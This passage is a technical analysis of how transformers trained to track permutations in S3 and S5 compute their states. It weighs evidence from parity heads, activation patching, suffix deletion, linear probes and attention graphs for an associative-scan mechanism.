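In the early layers of their parity-associative models, Li and colleagues found attention heads that attend mostly to odd actions, which they call parity heads. To measure this, they cut each test sequence to every length from 5 to 80 (5 to 50 on S5) and compared the head's average attention weight on odd actions with its average on even ones at each length. The parity head score is the percentage of lengths at which odd actions received significantly more weight, judged by a 95 per cent confidence interval.

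The table gives the three highest-scoring heads for each type of model, with their average scores over 100 sequences and the standard deviations. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

| Model | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, parity-associative | 90.1% ± 3.0 (layer 1, head 1) | 86.4% ± 8.2 (layer 1, head 4) | 67.1% ± 5.1 (layer 0, head 5) |
| S3, plain scan | 3.3% ± 4.5 (layer 0, head 4) | 3.0% ± 6.1 (layer 2, head 7) | 2.0% ± 4.0 (layer 11, head 0) |
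| S5, parity-associative | 83.6% ± 9.6 (layer 3, head 3) | 80.6% ± 6.2 (layer 3, head 2) | 50.3% ± 22.4 (layer 2, head 6) |
| S5, plain scan | 5.9% ± 8.2 (layer 0, head 7) | 3.8% ± 5.4 (layer 0, head 3) | 3.2% ± 4.3 (layer 0, head 0) |

A head with no preference would pass the test at a few per cent of lengths by chance. The best heads of the plain-scan models pass at about that rate, so the gap between the two types is very large. The third S5 head is a weaker case because its score varies so much between sequences.

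The scores don't fully explain how these heads produce a count. Attention weights add up to one, so a head that divided all its weight among the odd actions would output an average of vectors that all mean "odd". That average would be the same for three odd actions as for four. A head that spread its weight evenly over *all* actions would preserve the proportion of odd ones, as in Liu and colleagues' construction, but its parity head score would be close to zero.

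A parity head can still count odd actions if it also gives constant weight to some reference, such as the position's own vector. If the reference and each of c odd actions get equal weight, the reference's share of attention is 1/(c+1), which depends on the number of odd actions but not on the length of the sequence. This would distinguish one odd action in two from two in four. However, the shares get very close together as c grows. They are 1/5 and 1/6 for four and five odd actions, but 1/51 and 1/52 for fifty and fifty-one, a difference of about 0.0004.

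Dividing the sequence among several heads would help, because each would have fewer odd actions to count. Li and colleagues found some division of this kind, with one head responding to odd actions around the middle of the sequence and another to those near the end. They do not report whether the heads use a reference, or whether the model loses parity when the heads are switched off. The scores show that a distinctive attention pattern accompanies this mechanism, but the counting is an inference.

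### A prism for three cups

Someone watching a shell game with three cups can work out the final order by following one cup and counting the swaps. Once they know where cup C is, the other two cups can be in only two orders, one reached by an even number of swaps and the other by an odd number.

| Cup C ends in | Even state | Odd state |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 231 (CAB) | 321 (CBA) |
| Position 2 | 312 (BCA) | 132 (ACB) |
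| Position 3 | 123 (ABC) | 213 (BAC) |

The final vectors of the parity-associative S3 models have the same structure. When Li and colleagues plotted the vectors for the six states in three dimensions, they found a triangular prism. One axis gives the parity, with the three even states in one plane and the three odd states in a parallel plane. The position within the plane gives the cluster, and each of the three clusters pairs an even state with the odd state directly opposite it. Li and colleagues say the clusters are spaced 60 degrees apart, which is the angle at each corner of an equilateral triangle. Measured from the centre, the corners are 120 degrees apart.

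This arrangement makes the last step simple. The output layer can score each parity and each cluster, then add the two scores for each state. The right state has the highest total whenever the parity and the cluster are both right.

The prism is a real finding because six states need not form one. The odd triangle could have been twisted relative to the even one, as in an octahedron, and then no odd state would have had a unique even partner. A parity axis is less distinctive, since at least one S3 model of the plain type, a GPT-2 trained from scratch, also separates odd from even states in its last layer. The parity-associative models have parity available several layers earlier.

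The states that share a cluster vary from run to run. The table above shows Li and colleagues' example pairing. They suggest that each pairing reflects a choice of generators, a swap and a rotation from which the model builds all six permutations. In their example, the swap 213 turns each member of a cluster into the other, and a rotation leads from one cluster to another.

The pairings are not evidence for or against this suggestion, because any pairing a model learned would have matched some choice of generators. Three even states can be paired with three odd states in only six ways. Three of these pairings group states by where a particular cup is, and the other three by which cup is in a particular position. All six divide the states into cosets of some swap.

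The prism describes vectors near the end of the computation, when the model has almost finished computing the state. At layer 3, the second store might hold intermediate products in a very different form.

An experiment by Zhang and Li on S4 provides evidence that a model uses such a parity axis. In three transformers, one direction in the final vectors separated the average even state from the average odd state. Zhang and Li took pairs of sequences whose states had opposite parity and exchanged only the part of the vector along that direction. In every pair, the predicted parity switched to that of the other sequence. When they exchanged everything except that part, the predicted parity never switched.

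### Four clusters for five objects

S5 has 120 states, too many to show cleanly in three dimensions. Li and colleagues plotted the next-to-last layer of one parity-associative Pythia-160M with parity on one axis and two directions perpendicular to it on the others. The odd and even states again mirror each other across the parity axis. In the plane of the other two axes, the states form four clusters, one in the centre and three projecting outwards. The position of object 1 determines a state's cluster, with positions 4 and 5 sharing one.

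The clusters provide only a small part of the information needed to identify the state. For each position of object 1 there are 24 states, 12 of each parity, so even knowing the parity and the exact position leaves 12 candidates. The rest of the information must lie in directions the plot doesn't show.

The merging of positions 4 and 5 may also be an artifact of the plot. Suppose the model represents the five positions of object 1 as five points that are all the same distance from each other, which requires four dimensions. Viewed from one angle, three of the points form a triangle and the other two coincide at its centre. This would match the reported picture if positions 4 and 5 share the central cluster, but Li and colleagues do not specify which cluster they share. Zhang and Li measured five nearly equidistant points in recurrent networks trained on A5, in the part of the network's memory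 that tracks a single object. Nobody has reported the same measurement for the S5 transformers.

### Why the second store needs the first

Li and colleagues' sketch updates the second store without using the first. The multiplication rule for permutations makes this impossible if the second store holds only the complement. They do not discuss this, but a short calculation on S3 shows it.

In the pair (k, e), the complement k corresponds to the cup at the front of the row, which is A for k = 0, C for k = 1 and B for k = 2. Suppose the first block has k = 0 and the second has k = 1. The first leaves cup A at the front, and the second brings whatever is in position 3 to the front. If the first block is 123, position 3 holds cup C, so the product has k = 1. If the first block is 132, position 3 holds cup B, so the product has k = 2. The complement of the product therefore depends on the parity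 of the left block as well as on the two complements, because that parity sets the sign of the second rotation in the rule for multiplying pairs.

Choosing another pairing does not remove the problem. Suppose the store holds the position of cup C instead. The first block determines where the cup arrives, and the second block determines where it goes from there. Finding that final position requires the whole of the second block, so the missing information here is the parity of the *right* block.

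Li and colleagues' example could be of either kind, because their notation varies. In the main text, a string of digits lists where each object goes, so the clusters give the position of the third object. In their natural-language experiment, 312 means moving the last item to the front, so the digits list the objects in the row in order. On that reading, the same clusters give the object in the third position, and merging requires the parity of the left block.

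Zhang and Li prove a general result that rules out every such pairing. Suppose each permutation has a summary, and the summaries of two blocks always determine the summary of their product. Then the permutations with the same summary as the identity form a normal subgroup, and two permutations have the same summary exactly when they lie in the same coset of that subgroup.

We can see why on S3. Suppose a mergeable summary is the same for some swap x and the identity. Then for any rotation r, it must also be the same for r x r⁻¹ and r r⁻¹, since the blocks around x are the same in both products. But r r⁻¹ is the identity, and as r varies, r x r⁻¹ runs through all three swaps. So all the swaps have the same summary as the identity. Every permutation is a product of swaps, so every permutation has that summary too. A summary with three clusters of two always puts the identity together with a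 swap, so it cannot be merged without further information.

Parity is the only part of a permutation in S3 or S5 that a model can combine exactly, block by block, while ignoring the rest. Any summary that can be combined this way corresponds to a normal subgroup, and each group has only three: the identity, the alternating group (A3 or A5), and the whole group. These correspond, in order, to the whole permutation, its parity, and a constant that contains no information.

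The spectator at the shell game avoids this difficulty by seeing every move in full. A spectator who knows the position of cup C and the whole next action also knows the cup's next position. Zhang and Li prove that sequential updates of this kind are possible for the right cosets of any subgroup, normal or not. The difficulty arises in a tree because both factors are summaries.

The parity-associative scan can therefore merge its blocks in two ways. The second store can keep each block's own parity, in which case it carries whole permutations and the early parity store adds nothing to the merging. Alternatively, the scan can get a block's parity from the early parity store, by taking the difference between the running parities at the block's end and just before its beginning. At layer 3, for example, position 11 merges actions 4 to 7 with actions 8 to 11. The right block's parity is the difference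 between the parities stored at positions 11 and 7, and the model reads from both positions anyway. The left block's parity depends on positions 7 and 3, so an attention head also has to fetch the parity at position 3.

Zhang and Li's theorem applies to exact summaries that depend only on the product of a block. A trained network can keep extra details in its vectors and tolerate small errors, so the theorem limits what the second store could do but doesn't show what it does.

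### A scan that S3 does not need

If the running parities are already available, S3 does not need a scan, because the signed count of rotations gives the complement. Each position can work out its own sign from the previous parity, which it finds by subtracting the parity of its action from the parity of its state, without reading from any other position.

In the eight-action example from the plain scan, the parities before the successive actions are even, even, odd, even, even, odd, even and even. The sum is therefore

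+1 + 0 − 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 + 2 + 1 = 2

which is the rotation that the scan took three rounds to find. The signed count needs only one.

Li and colleagues looked for this parallel method in their models. Computing all the parities first completes half of it, and the second half is another count, but they found no model that finishes this way. Their patching experiments indicate that even on S3, the models build up the complement over longer and longer blocks.

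Modular counting is unlikely to be the obstacle. Zhang and Li trained a four-layer transformer on C8, where composing actions means adding numbers modulo 8, and it got 99.26 per cent of the states right from position 17 to position 100. In S3, the numbers also need signs, which depend on everything that came before.

This makes the signed count sensitive to mistakes in the first store. If a sign is wrong and the rotation is not zero, the sum is also wrong unless another mistake cancels the error. If each running parity were right 99 per cent of the time and errors were independent, the signed count would give the correct complement at position 99 only about 58 per cent of the time. A scan that carries each block's parity along does not depend on the first store in this way, so during training it could start to improve before the parities are reliable. But this explanation is weaker once the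 model computes parity almost perfectly, and a signed count could still emerge then.

The models might instead add signed rotations in a tree, since a scan works for addition too. The blocks would double in the same way, but each node would only add two numbers modulo 3, without using parity once the signs are in place. Tracing how far information has travelled would not distinguish this from a scan that merges clusters and parities. The complement's spread in doubling blocks is therefore evidence for a tree, but it doesn't show what the nodes compute.

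### What parity leaves to do on S5

On S5 the same trick makes the problem smaller but does not remove the scan. Every action can be written as an even permutation, followed by one fixed swap, say of objects 1 and 2, if the action is odd. The swaps can then be moved to the end of the product. Each time a swap moves past an even permutation, it exchanges the roles of 1 and 2 in that permutation. If the running parities are known, each position can make this exchange independently, just as it can reverse a rotation on S3.

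Once parity is separated out, a product of even permutations remains. On S3 these commute, so the product becomes a count, but on S5 they are members of A5, where order still matters. A5 cannot be split further, so by Zhang and Li's theorem there is no other summary like parity to separate out. Every block in the scan has to carry full information about one of 60 permutations.

Parity therefore doesn't reduce the number of rounds on S5, but it makes each multiplication smaller. The lookup table shrinks from 14,400 pairs to 7,200 entries, each for two complements and one parity. Exchanging objects 1 and 2 in advance, where needed, reduces this to 3,600. For S3, the three sizes are 36, 18 and 9. Even the smallest S5 table has slightly more entries than a layer of Pythia-160M has units, so a model with one unit per entry would have to leave some entries out.

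Li and colleagues suspect that the real merging step relies on something like this. They call the step brittle and suggest that it may be based on heuristics or memorization, but they have not reverse-engineered it.

The layers spent on parity could add to the difficulty. If the scan has to wait for the running parities, its seven doublings leave a twelve-layer model only five layers to compute them. Li and colleagues used patching to locate the parity computation at around layers 3 to 5, so the scan would have almost no layers to spare if it waited.

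## What replacing activations shows about each mechanism

The estimate of layers 3 to 5 comes from prefix patching. At one layer, Li and colleagues copy the vectors at positions 0 to p from a clean run into a corrupted run whose input differs only in its first action, a_0.

The two sequences differ only in a_0, so at any layer the runs can differ only at positions a_0 has already influenced. The shortest prefix that restores the last answer therefore shows how far the relevant influence has moved. The candidate algorithms differ in how far they have moved it by each layer.

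### The boundary each algorithm predicts

The eight-action example starts with a_0 = 231 and ends in the state 213. Replacing 231 with 312 changes the final state to 132.

In the sequential method, position l holds the state s_l after layer l, and the next position reads it in the next layer. Replacing the activations of a prefix at layer l therefore restores the answer if the prefix includes position l. On a map with one row per layer and one column per prefix length, the boundary between prefixes that restore the answer and those that don't moves one column per row, marking off a triangle.

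The constant-depth method for S3 counts parities first and then adds up signed rotations. Both 231 and 312 are even, so replacing one with the other leaves every running parity unchanged. The two runs therefore differ only at position 0 until the last position adds up the rotations, and until then copying position 0 alone is enough. Afterwards the last position holds the whole answer and copying any shorter prefix has no effect, which gives the map an L shape.

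In the associative scan, position 1 reads a_0 from position 0 at layer 1, and position 3 reads a product containing a_0 from position 1 at layer 2. At layer 3, position 7 gets its final state by reading the product of the first four actions from position 3. The influence of a_0 on the last answer is therefore at position 0 after layer 0, position 1 after layer 1, position 3 after layer 2 and position 7 after layer 3. Positions 0 to 2 also hold products that contain a_0 after layer 2, but position 7 never reads those, so copying them alone would not change the last answer.

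The table shows the last position that a prefix must include to restore the answer, assuming the constant-depth method needs one layer for each count.

| After layer | Sequential | Constant depth | Associative scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

For the scan, the boundary after layer l is at position 2^l − 1, so the required prefix doubles in length with each layer. This pattern is exact only when the number of actions is a power of two. With a hundred actions, position 35 reads from position 3 at layer 6, and position 99 reads from position 35 at layer 7. The boundary after layers 0 to 7 is then at positions 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 35 and 99.

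Li and colleagues describe a smoother version, in which the answer at position t depends on position t/2 one layer earlier and on position t/4 two layers earlier. A map with steady exponential growth would be evidence for some tree of products, but not for this exact schedule.

### Why parity splits the pairs into two kinds

For the parity-associative scan, the prediction depends on whether the replacement changes the parity of a_0. Changing the parity of one action changes the parity of every state after it, so the replacement changes the parity of a_0 exactly when the two final states have different parities.

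Replacing 231 with 312 keeps the parity, so the first store, which holds the running parities, is the same in both runs, and only the second store differs. The scan builds up the second store, so the boundary should move through positions 0, 1, 3 and 7, as in a plain scan.

Replacing 231 with 321 flips the parity and changes the final state from 213 to 123. Before the model has counted the odd actions, copying position 0 still restores both the parity and the complement. Once it has counted them, position 7 holds the wrong parity, and copying a prefix that ends before position 7 cannot correct it, though a long enough prefix can still restore the complement. Written as (rotation, parity), the clean state is (2,1) and the corrupted state is (0,0). The patched model combines the clean rotation with the corrupted parity and gets (2,0), or 312, which is wrong for both sequences.

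How this mixed answer scores depends on the logits. Suppose that the output layer adds one score for the parity and one for the cluster, as the prism allows. Let P be the logit advantage of the parity that the model has computed over the other one, and C the advantage of its cluster over the rival cluster. The logit difference is C + P in the clean run, −(C + P) in the corrupted run and C − P in the patched run. The normalized score is therefore

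NLD = ((C − P) + (C + P)) / (2(C + P)) = C / (C + P)

If the two advantages are equal, the score is 0.5, even though the patched model gives the wrong answer every time. If the clean and corrupted states belong to the same cluster, as when 132 replaces 231, there is no complement to restore and the score is 0.

Li and colleagues predict that averaging over both kinds of pair gives a map with two regions, one fully restored and one about half restored. The exact value in the second region depends on the group and the measure. On S3, two of the five possible replacements keep the parity and score 1. Of the other three, two score 0.5 and one scores 0 if the advantages are equal, so the average score is 0.6. Counting restored answers instead would give 0.4. On S5, where 59 of the 119 possible replacements keep the parity, the average score is 0.74 and the count gives just under 0.5.

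Li and colleagues label the scale of their maps as the normalized logit difference but describe each cell as the probability of the correct final state, so the shade of the middle region is weak evidence on its own. Separating the pairs by parity is much more informative.

### Two clusters of trained models

On both S3 and S5, the patching maps of the trained models fall into two broad clusters. In one, the boundary moves exponentially with depth, as in a plain scan. The other also has the partly restored middle region. Models trained identically except for the order of the data could fall into different clusters. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model's overall pattern was the sequential triangle or the constant-depth L.

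They then separated the pairs by parity:

| Model type | Final states share a parity | Final states differ in parity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scan | exponential boundary | exponential boundary |
| Parity-associative | exponential boundary | roughly the constant-depth pattern |

In the plain-scan models, the pattern is the same whether or not the parity of a_0 is flipped, so these models compute parity together with the rest of the state. In the parity-associative models, pairs that flip the parity produce very different patterns from pairs that preserve it, as predicted.

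The same-parity pairs are also the best evidence that the S3 models do not use the constant-depth method throughout. That method also computes the parities early, so opposite-parity pairs would give similar results under it. But same-parity pairs would give an L-shaped pattern, because the changed rotation would stay at position 0 until the final count. The trained models instead pass it along in growing steps.

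The opposite-parity pairs show when parity reaches the last position. The model's answer has the right parity if Li and colleagues restore a prefix before about layers 3 to 5, and the wrong parity if they restore it after those layers. This result is more specific than a score near one half, because if the patch had merely disrupted the model, we would expect answers of both parities.

The wrong-parity answers are also relevant to the unexplained merging step. If each block in the second store carried its own parity, restoring a prefix would also restore the right parity. To produce these answers, the output would then have to depend on the early parity store instead.

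Alternatively, the scan may compute a block's parity from the running parities. In a patched run, those parities are clean up to position p and corrupted after it, so the parity of any block that spans this boundary would be wrong, and the complement could be too. Li and colleagues report that the model in this region has information about "some aspects" of the complement, which does not clearly favour either account. Checking how often the patched answer has exactly the clean complement but the wrong parity would help distinguish the two accounts.

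The same-parity map could also show whether the scan starts only after parity is computed. If so, the boundary should stay at position 0 until around layers 3 to 5. If the scan starts earlier, its seven doublings fit much more easily into twelve layers. Li and colleagues do not discuss this timing.

Over 200 pairs of S3 sequences, the maps' standard deviations across inputs were generally low for the plain-scan model and for both kinds of pair in the parity-associative model. The maps are therefore not averages over inputs that behave very differently. This check doesn't cover S5 or the variation between training runs.

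Zhang and Li trained four more models on S3 with the same architecture and similar settings. One learned parity first, and three resembled the plain scan. This supports the existence of two types, but they sorted the models by accuracy at different lengths, which does not replicate the patching test.

### Deleting later positions

Prefix patching follows only the first action. To find out where the model keeps the others, Li and colleagues overwrote vectors with zeros and measured the damage:

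damage = (LD(x) − LD(x with deletion)) / LD(x)

A damage of 0 means the deletion had no effect on the model's preference for the right answer, and 1 means it removed the preference entirely. A high score therefore means that the deleted vector was important, whereas in prefix patching it means that the repair succeeded.

In suffix deletion, the experimenters delete every position from a chosen one up to the one before last. In single-position deletion, they delete one position at a time. The associative scan makes a clear prediction for both. In the eight-action example, the last position needs the following other positions to complete its answer:

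| After layer | Other positions still needed | Positions deletable just before the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | none |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 to 6 |
| 3 | none | 0 to 6 |

After layer 1, position 7 holds a_6 a_7, so it no longer needs position 6 but still needs the other three pairs, at positions 1, 3 and 5. The deletable suffix grows from length 0 to 1, 3 and then 7.

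The other algorithms should produce different patterns. In the sequential method, each action stays at its own position until the running state reaches it, so the suffix of unread actions remains essential. In the constant-depth method, every position can matter until the final count, after which none does.

In both types of trained model, Li and colleagues could delete exponentially longer suffixes at deeper layers without affecting the answer. Deletion replaces activations with zero vectors, which removes whatever the model stored at those positions, so this result extends the evidence from a_0 to the later actions. Prefix patching could not have shown where information about the later actions moved, because those actions are the same in the clean and corrupted runs.

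In the early layers, deleting any single position does great damage. This suggests that neighbouring positions there do not simply hold spare copies of each block, since removing one copy would then do little harm. The important positions become sparser with depth, and by the last layers no single deletion matters. A suffix test alone could not reveal the gaps between important positions, because it removes important and unimportant positions together.

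Li and colleagues leave the last position out of the suffix test, which is meant to find which other positions the last one still uses. The last position holds the information the model has already gathered for its answer, so overwriting it almost always destroys the prediction, whatever the algorithm. Prefix patching is similarly uninformative when it covers every position, including the last. Copying all the clean vectors makes the rest of the computation identical to the clean run, so the score is 1 by construction.

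Replacing activations with zeros is crude, because the model does not normally produce a zero vector at any position. The model still computes a fixed response to the zero vector, and attention heads may give that position more or less weight than before. A wrong answer may therefore come from these effects rather than from the lost information.

Harmless deletions are stronger evidence than harmful ones, because the model still answers correctly despite both the lost information and the disturbance. The growing stretch of positions that Li and colleagues can delete safely is therefore more convincing than the damage in the early layers. Prefix patching doesn't replace activations with zeros, but it can also create unusual combinations. In a parity-associative model, a clean prefix next to corrupted later positions may give running parities that no single sequence could produce.

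### Location is not content

Li and colleagues state that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient for the algorithms. A model that runs an associative scan should produce an exponential boundary, but so should a tree that only adds signed rotations or one that joins three blocks per layer.

A model could instead gather *lists* of actions and multiply them later. After layer 2, position 3 would hold the separate actions a_0, a_1, a_2 and a_3 instead of their product. The prefix and deletion maps would be the same as for a scan, because the information would be in the same places.

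Such a model is implausible for a hundred actions, because its last layers would have to hold a very long list and multiply it almost at once. But it is quite plausible for the first few blocks. A table of all sequences of four S3 actions has 1,296 entries, which would fit in one layer of Pythia-160M. A trained network could therefore collect four actions before multiplying any of them.

Patching a whole prefix cannot distinguish these cases, because it copies everything at those positions. After layer 2 of an ideal scan, the first four positions hold the states s_0 to s_3, and a real network may also keep some information about the original actions. A score of 1 shows that the copied vectors contain enough information to restore the correct answer, but not which part the model used.

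The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean vectors into a corrupted run tests whether a prefix is enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted vectors into a clean run tests whether the answer depends on that prefix. If a_0 influences the answer along two routes and either is sufficient, the first test will detect a single route but the second may detect neither. If the model needs both routes, the second test will detect a single route but the first may detect neither. Running both tests would show whether the boundary is as sharp as the idealized scan requires.

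An experiment by Zhang and Li shows how large the gap between location and content can be. They studied three transformers that track three whole numbers as actions change them. Some actions change the first number by one. Others change the second by one and add the first number to the third, or subtract it. To predict the third number, a model therefore needs information about the first number at the time of each action of the second kind.

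Zhang and Li made pairs of sequences in which the first number differed by 2 at one step. In the third attention layer, they copied the full key and value vectors at that position from one run to the other. These vectors determine how much attention the position receives and what information it passes on. The third number the models predicted moved, on average, by 64 to 91 per cent of the expected amount.

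Zhang and Li also tried to isolate the amount that the current action adds to the third number. A probe could read this amount from the output of the second layer's feed-forward network. When they transferred only the linear component associated with it, the prediction moved by at most about 0.02 per cent of the expected amount. This intervention and the copying of complete vectors act at different points in the network, so the comparison isn't exact. But although copying complete vectors clearly worked, it didn't show that the model used the quantity Zhang and Li had in mind.

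### Swapping one block at a time

A sharper test would be to replace a single intermediate product and predict the exact new answer. In the eight-action example, position 5 holds the product a_4 a_5 after layer 1. Here a_4 is 132 and a_5 is 321, so the product is 312. An experimenter could replace only this vector with the one from the same position and layer in a second sequence, the donor.

One donor could contain the same two actions in the opposite order, 321 and then 132. Their product is 231, so the final state should change from 213 to 321. Both sequences have the same actions and the same parity after this block, so only information about the order of the actions can explain the new answer.

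Another donor could contain 213 and then 132 at these positions. The first action differs from the original one, but the product is still 312. If the vector at position 5 passes on only the product, the final state should remain 213. The final state may also remain 213 if the model has stored a list of actions, because later layers may still be able to multiply the list correctly. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter would also need to compare the vectors from many donors. If only the product is passed on, donors with the same product should have nearly interchangeable vectors, and the remaining differences should not affect later layers.

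The doubling schedule also predicts which positions the swap should affect. At layer 2, position 7 reads from position 5, but position 6 reads from position 4. The swap should therefore change the answers at positions 5 and 7 but not at position 6. In a longer sequence, it should also change the answers at positions 9, 11 and so on, but not at the positions between them. A model that updated a single running state from left to right would not show this alternation.

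In a parity-associative model, the experimenter could also replace a block with one that has the same complement but the opposite parity. This should reverse the direction of later rotations if blocks carry their own parity, and leave it unchanged if the scan relies on the early parity store.

Li and colleagues report no swaps of this kind. Zhang and Li come closer to isolating what a vector contains, but they make their swaps at the end of the computation rather than inside a scan. Their exchange of the parity direction on S4 was part of a larger experiment on 40 saved models trained on eleven groups. In each model, they exchanged only the few directions that separate the average final vectors of the quotient classes.

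Each of the 39 models that predicted the class reliably switched to the donor's class in at least 93 per cent of pairs. Exchanging everything except those directions, or exchanging the same number of random directions, caused a switch in less than 1 per cent. The size of the change alone therefore cannot explain the switches.

To apply the same method to a scan, one would group the vectors at an early layer by the product of their block, then exchange only the directions that separate the products. The choice of layer and position matters. When Zhang and Li replaced one complete vector just before the last layer, later predictions hardly changed, whereas in recurrent networks the effect of a swapped state did carry over to later predictions.

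The result for transformers is not evidence against a scan, because only one layer remained after the replacement, and an intermediate product has to enter the computation early enough for a later position to read it. The deletion maps could help, because they show which positions the model still needs at each layer.

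## What probes and attention patterns show, and what they leave undecided

Patching shows where information about an action is, but not what form it takes. A linear probe can check whether a position already holds its finished state. This can help distinguish the candidate algorithms, because they finish the states on different schedules.

### The curves each algorithm predicts

The sequential method computes one more state per layer, so a probe at layer l should be able to read about l/T of the states in a sequence of length T. A scan has computed the first 2^l states by layer l, or 2^l/T of the total. The constant-depth method for S3 computes every state and every parity within a few layers.

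For the parity-associative scan, Li and colleagues predict the same exponential curve for the state, but they predict that probes can read parity at every position from a fixed early depth. In a plain associative scan, probes should be able to read parity only as fast as they can read the state, and only if the model encodes parity linearly.

A probe's accuracy is higher than the share of finished states because the probe also guesses the unfinished ones, and on S3 one guess in six is right. If a share f of the states is finished, the accuracy is therefore f + (1 − f)/6, or f + (1 − f)/3 if the probe can also read the parity of the unfinished states. The table gives these values for a hundred actions.

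| After layer | Finished, sequential | Finished, scan | S3 state probe, plain scan | S3 state probe, parity already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 18% | 34% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 18% | 35% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 4% | 8% | 23% | 39% |
| 4 | 5% | 16% | 30% | 44% |
| 5 | 6% | 32% | 43% | 55% |
| 6 | 7% | 64% | 70% | 76% |
| 7 | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On S5, knowing the parity raises the chance of guessing the state correctly only from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60. The two mechanisms therefore produce almost the same state-probe curves, and only a parity probe can distinguish them.

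### What the probes found

In all the models, on both S3 and S5, the accuracy of the state probe rises roughly exponentially with depth. The parity probe succeeds in early layers of the parity-associative models, well before the state is readable, but only at the last layer or not at all in the plain-scan models.

"Roughly exponential" doesn't specify the growth rate. An ideal scan doubles the number of finished states at each layer, so it finishes a hundred states in seven layers. A model that spread the same growth evenly over twelve layers would multiply that number by only about 1.5 per layer, and its curve would still be exponential.

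Li and colleagues repeated the S3 probing for each sequence length from 5 to 100, because an average over all positions could also rise if every position improved a little. They recorded the probability that the probe gave to the correct final state. Deeper layers handled longer sequences, as a scan requires. In the parity-associative models, this probability reached about 1/3, the value expected from parity alone, at around layer 2, even for sequences whose exact state the probe could not yet read.

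Probes can read parity at layer 2, slightly earlier than layers 3 to 5, where patching located the parity computation. Layer 2 fits the attention evidence, since the strongest parity heads on S3 are in the model's second layer. The two estimates are compatible if later layers keep accumulating information about parity after a probe can already read it.

Li and colleagues trained ten probes of each kind on different random subsets of the S3 data, for both types of Pythia model. The standard deviation of the accuracy was below 0.001 at every layer, so the accuracy curves barely depend on which sequences a probe was trained on. This check does not measure how much the curves vary between trained models.

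The agreement between probing and patching is more persuasive. Li and colleagues report that every model with the plain-scan pattern under probing also had it under patching, and vice versa. The two methods could easily have disagreed, because a probe only reads the vectors, while patching changes the computation without reading them. Li and colleagues do not say how many models they tested both ways.

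Probes also help determine whether early layers only collect lists of actions to multiply later, which patching left open. A linear probe can only add up contributions from the separate entries of a list, and no such sum gives the parity of even two actions, let alone their product. So if a probe reliably reads the state of a short sequence at some layer, the model has already multiplied the actions by that layer.

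### How a probe can miss the parity of a state it can read

In some plain-scan models, one probe can decode the state almost perfectly from the last layer, while another probe trained on the same vectors cannot decode the state's parity.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. The theorem holds for losses that are convex in the prediction, including the cross-entropy loss usually used to train probes. A parity probe that stays at chance therefore indicates that the even and odd states have the same average vector.

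A model could easily make its state readable by a linear probe, but not the parity, by storing the permutation matrix, which records where each object goes. In S3, the three even permutations send each object to each position exactly once, so every entry of their average matrix is 1/3. The same is true of the three odd permutations. Because the two averages are equal, a linear probe cannot learn the parity. It can still read the state, because the right permutation matches the stored matrix in more places than any other. On S5 every entry of both averages is 1/5, with the same result.

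The parity is still in the matrix as its determinant, but computing a determinant involves multiplying entries together, which a linear probe cannot do. Li and colleagues did not test whether their plain-scan models use this kind of encoding. It would explain why the parity probe fails in some of them. If a model also had a separate parity signal, even a small one, the probe would be able to read parity at the last layer, as it does in the others.

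Zhang and Li found a similar case in models trained on the eight symmetries of a square. One model had learned a two-valued feature that was the product of two others. Probes could read both factors, but a probe for the product was right only 51.1 per cent of the time.

This limits what the parity probe can show about early layers. If the probe scores near chance at layer 3 of a plain-scan model, the model may not have computed the parity, or it may hold it in a form like the determinant. The main evidence against early parity in these models is therefore the patching result, in which changing the parity of the first action did not change the pattern. A probe with its own hidden layer would be a direct check.

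A failed probe is more convincing when the model's behaviour is consistent with it. In small transformers trained on three groups, Zhang and Li could read the quotient class with over 99.9 per cent accuracy, but probes for the individual member of the class scored 24.85, 12.60 and 8.24 per cent, close to the chance levels of 25, 12.5 and 8.33 per cent. The models' own predictions were also spread almost evenly over the members. The member probes were still at a disadvantage, because they had to predict each member's place in a sorted list whose numbering need not match anything in the model.

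### A tree among the attention weights

In a scan, each position at layer l must attend to the position 2^(l−1) places back. Li and colleagues looked for this pattern by drawing a plain-scan model's attention as a graph, with a node for each position at each layer.

The attention diagram shows an edge between two positions only if some head gave it a weight above 0.95. The earlier position also had to be among the three that the later one attended to most, and the later position among the ten that attended most to the earlier one. The edge also had to connect to the last position at the last layer, where the model makes its final prediction.

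For three sample sequences, the attention pattern looks like a tree. Later layers attend over wider stretches of the sequence, and the nodes in use are further apart. Some of the tree's edges are redundant, and some cross. Li and colleagues suspect that the pattern is several overlaid trees, some of which help predict states at earlier positions.

This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the ideal scan. In that scan, each position runs its own tree, but tracing back from the last position gives a single clean tree, because work that serves only other positions' answers leads to other nodes. The overlap would have to come from positions that do several jobs in the same layer. Alternatively, a layer may join more than two blocks, which would also add edges.

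One advantage of the high threshold is that it excludes edges from heads that average over many positions. A weight above 0.95 means that the head attends almost entirely to one position, which is the precise lookup a scan requires.

The branching shape is much weaker evidence, because if each node may keep up to three incoming edges, tracing backwards from a single node will produce something like a tree in many networks. The widening is more informative, since the sequential method would use edges of length one at every layer. But a scan would use edges of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and Li and colleagues do not report how often the edges have these lengths. An ideal scan would also use the same edges for every sequence of a given length, so comparing the graphs across many sequences would be a useful test.

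The pruning removes every head that spreads its attention, however much information that head carries. A high attention weight also doesn't guarantee that the information matters, because later layers may not use it. One could test the tree by blocking all attention outside it and checking whether the model still gives the right answer. Without such a test, the tree shows that the model contains connections a scan could use, but not that they are enough to produce the answer.

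### Deleting what a probe finds

Researchers often follow a successful probe with a deletion. They take the direction w that the probe uses, scaled to length 1, and remove it from the vector during a run:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

To test whether a model needs a piece of information, researchers try to delete it and then measure the model's accuracy. If accuracy falls, they conclude that the model needed the information, and if not, that it didn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the information in place.

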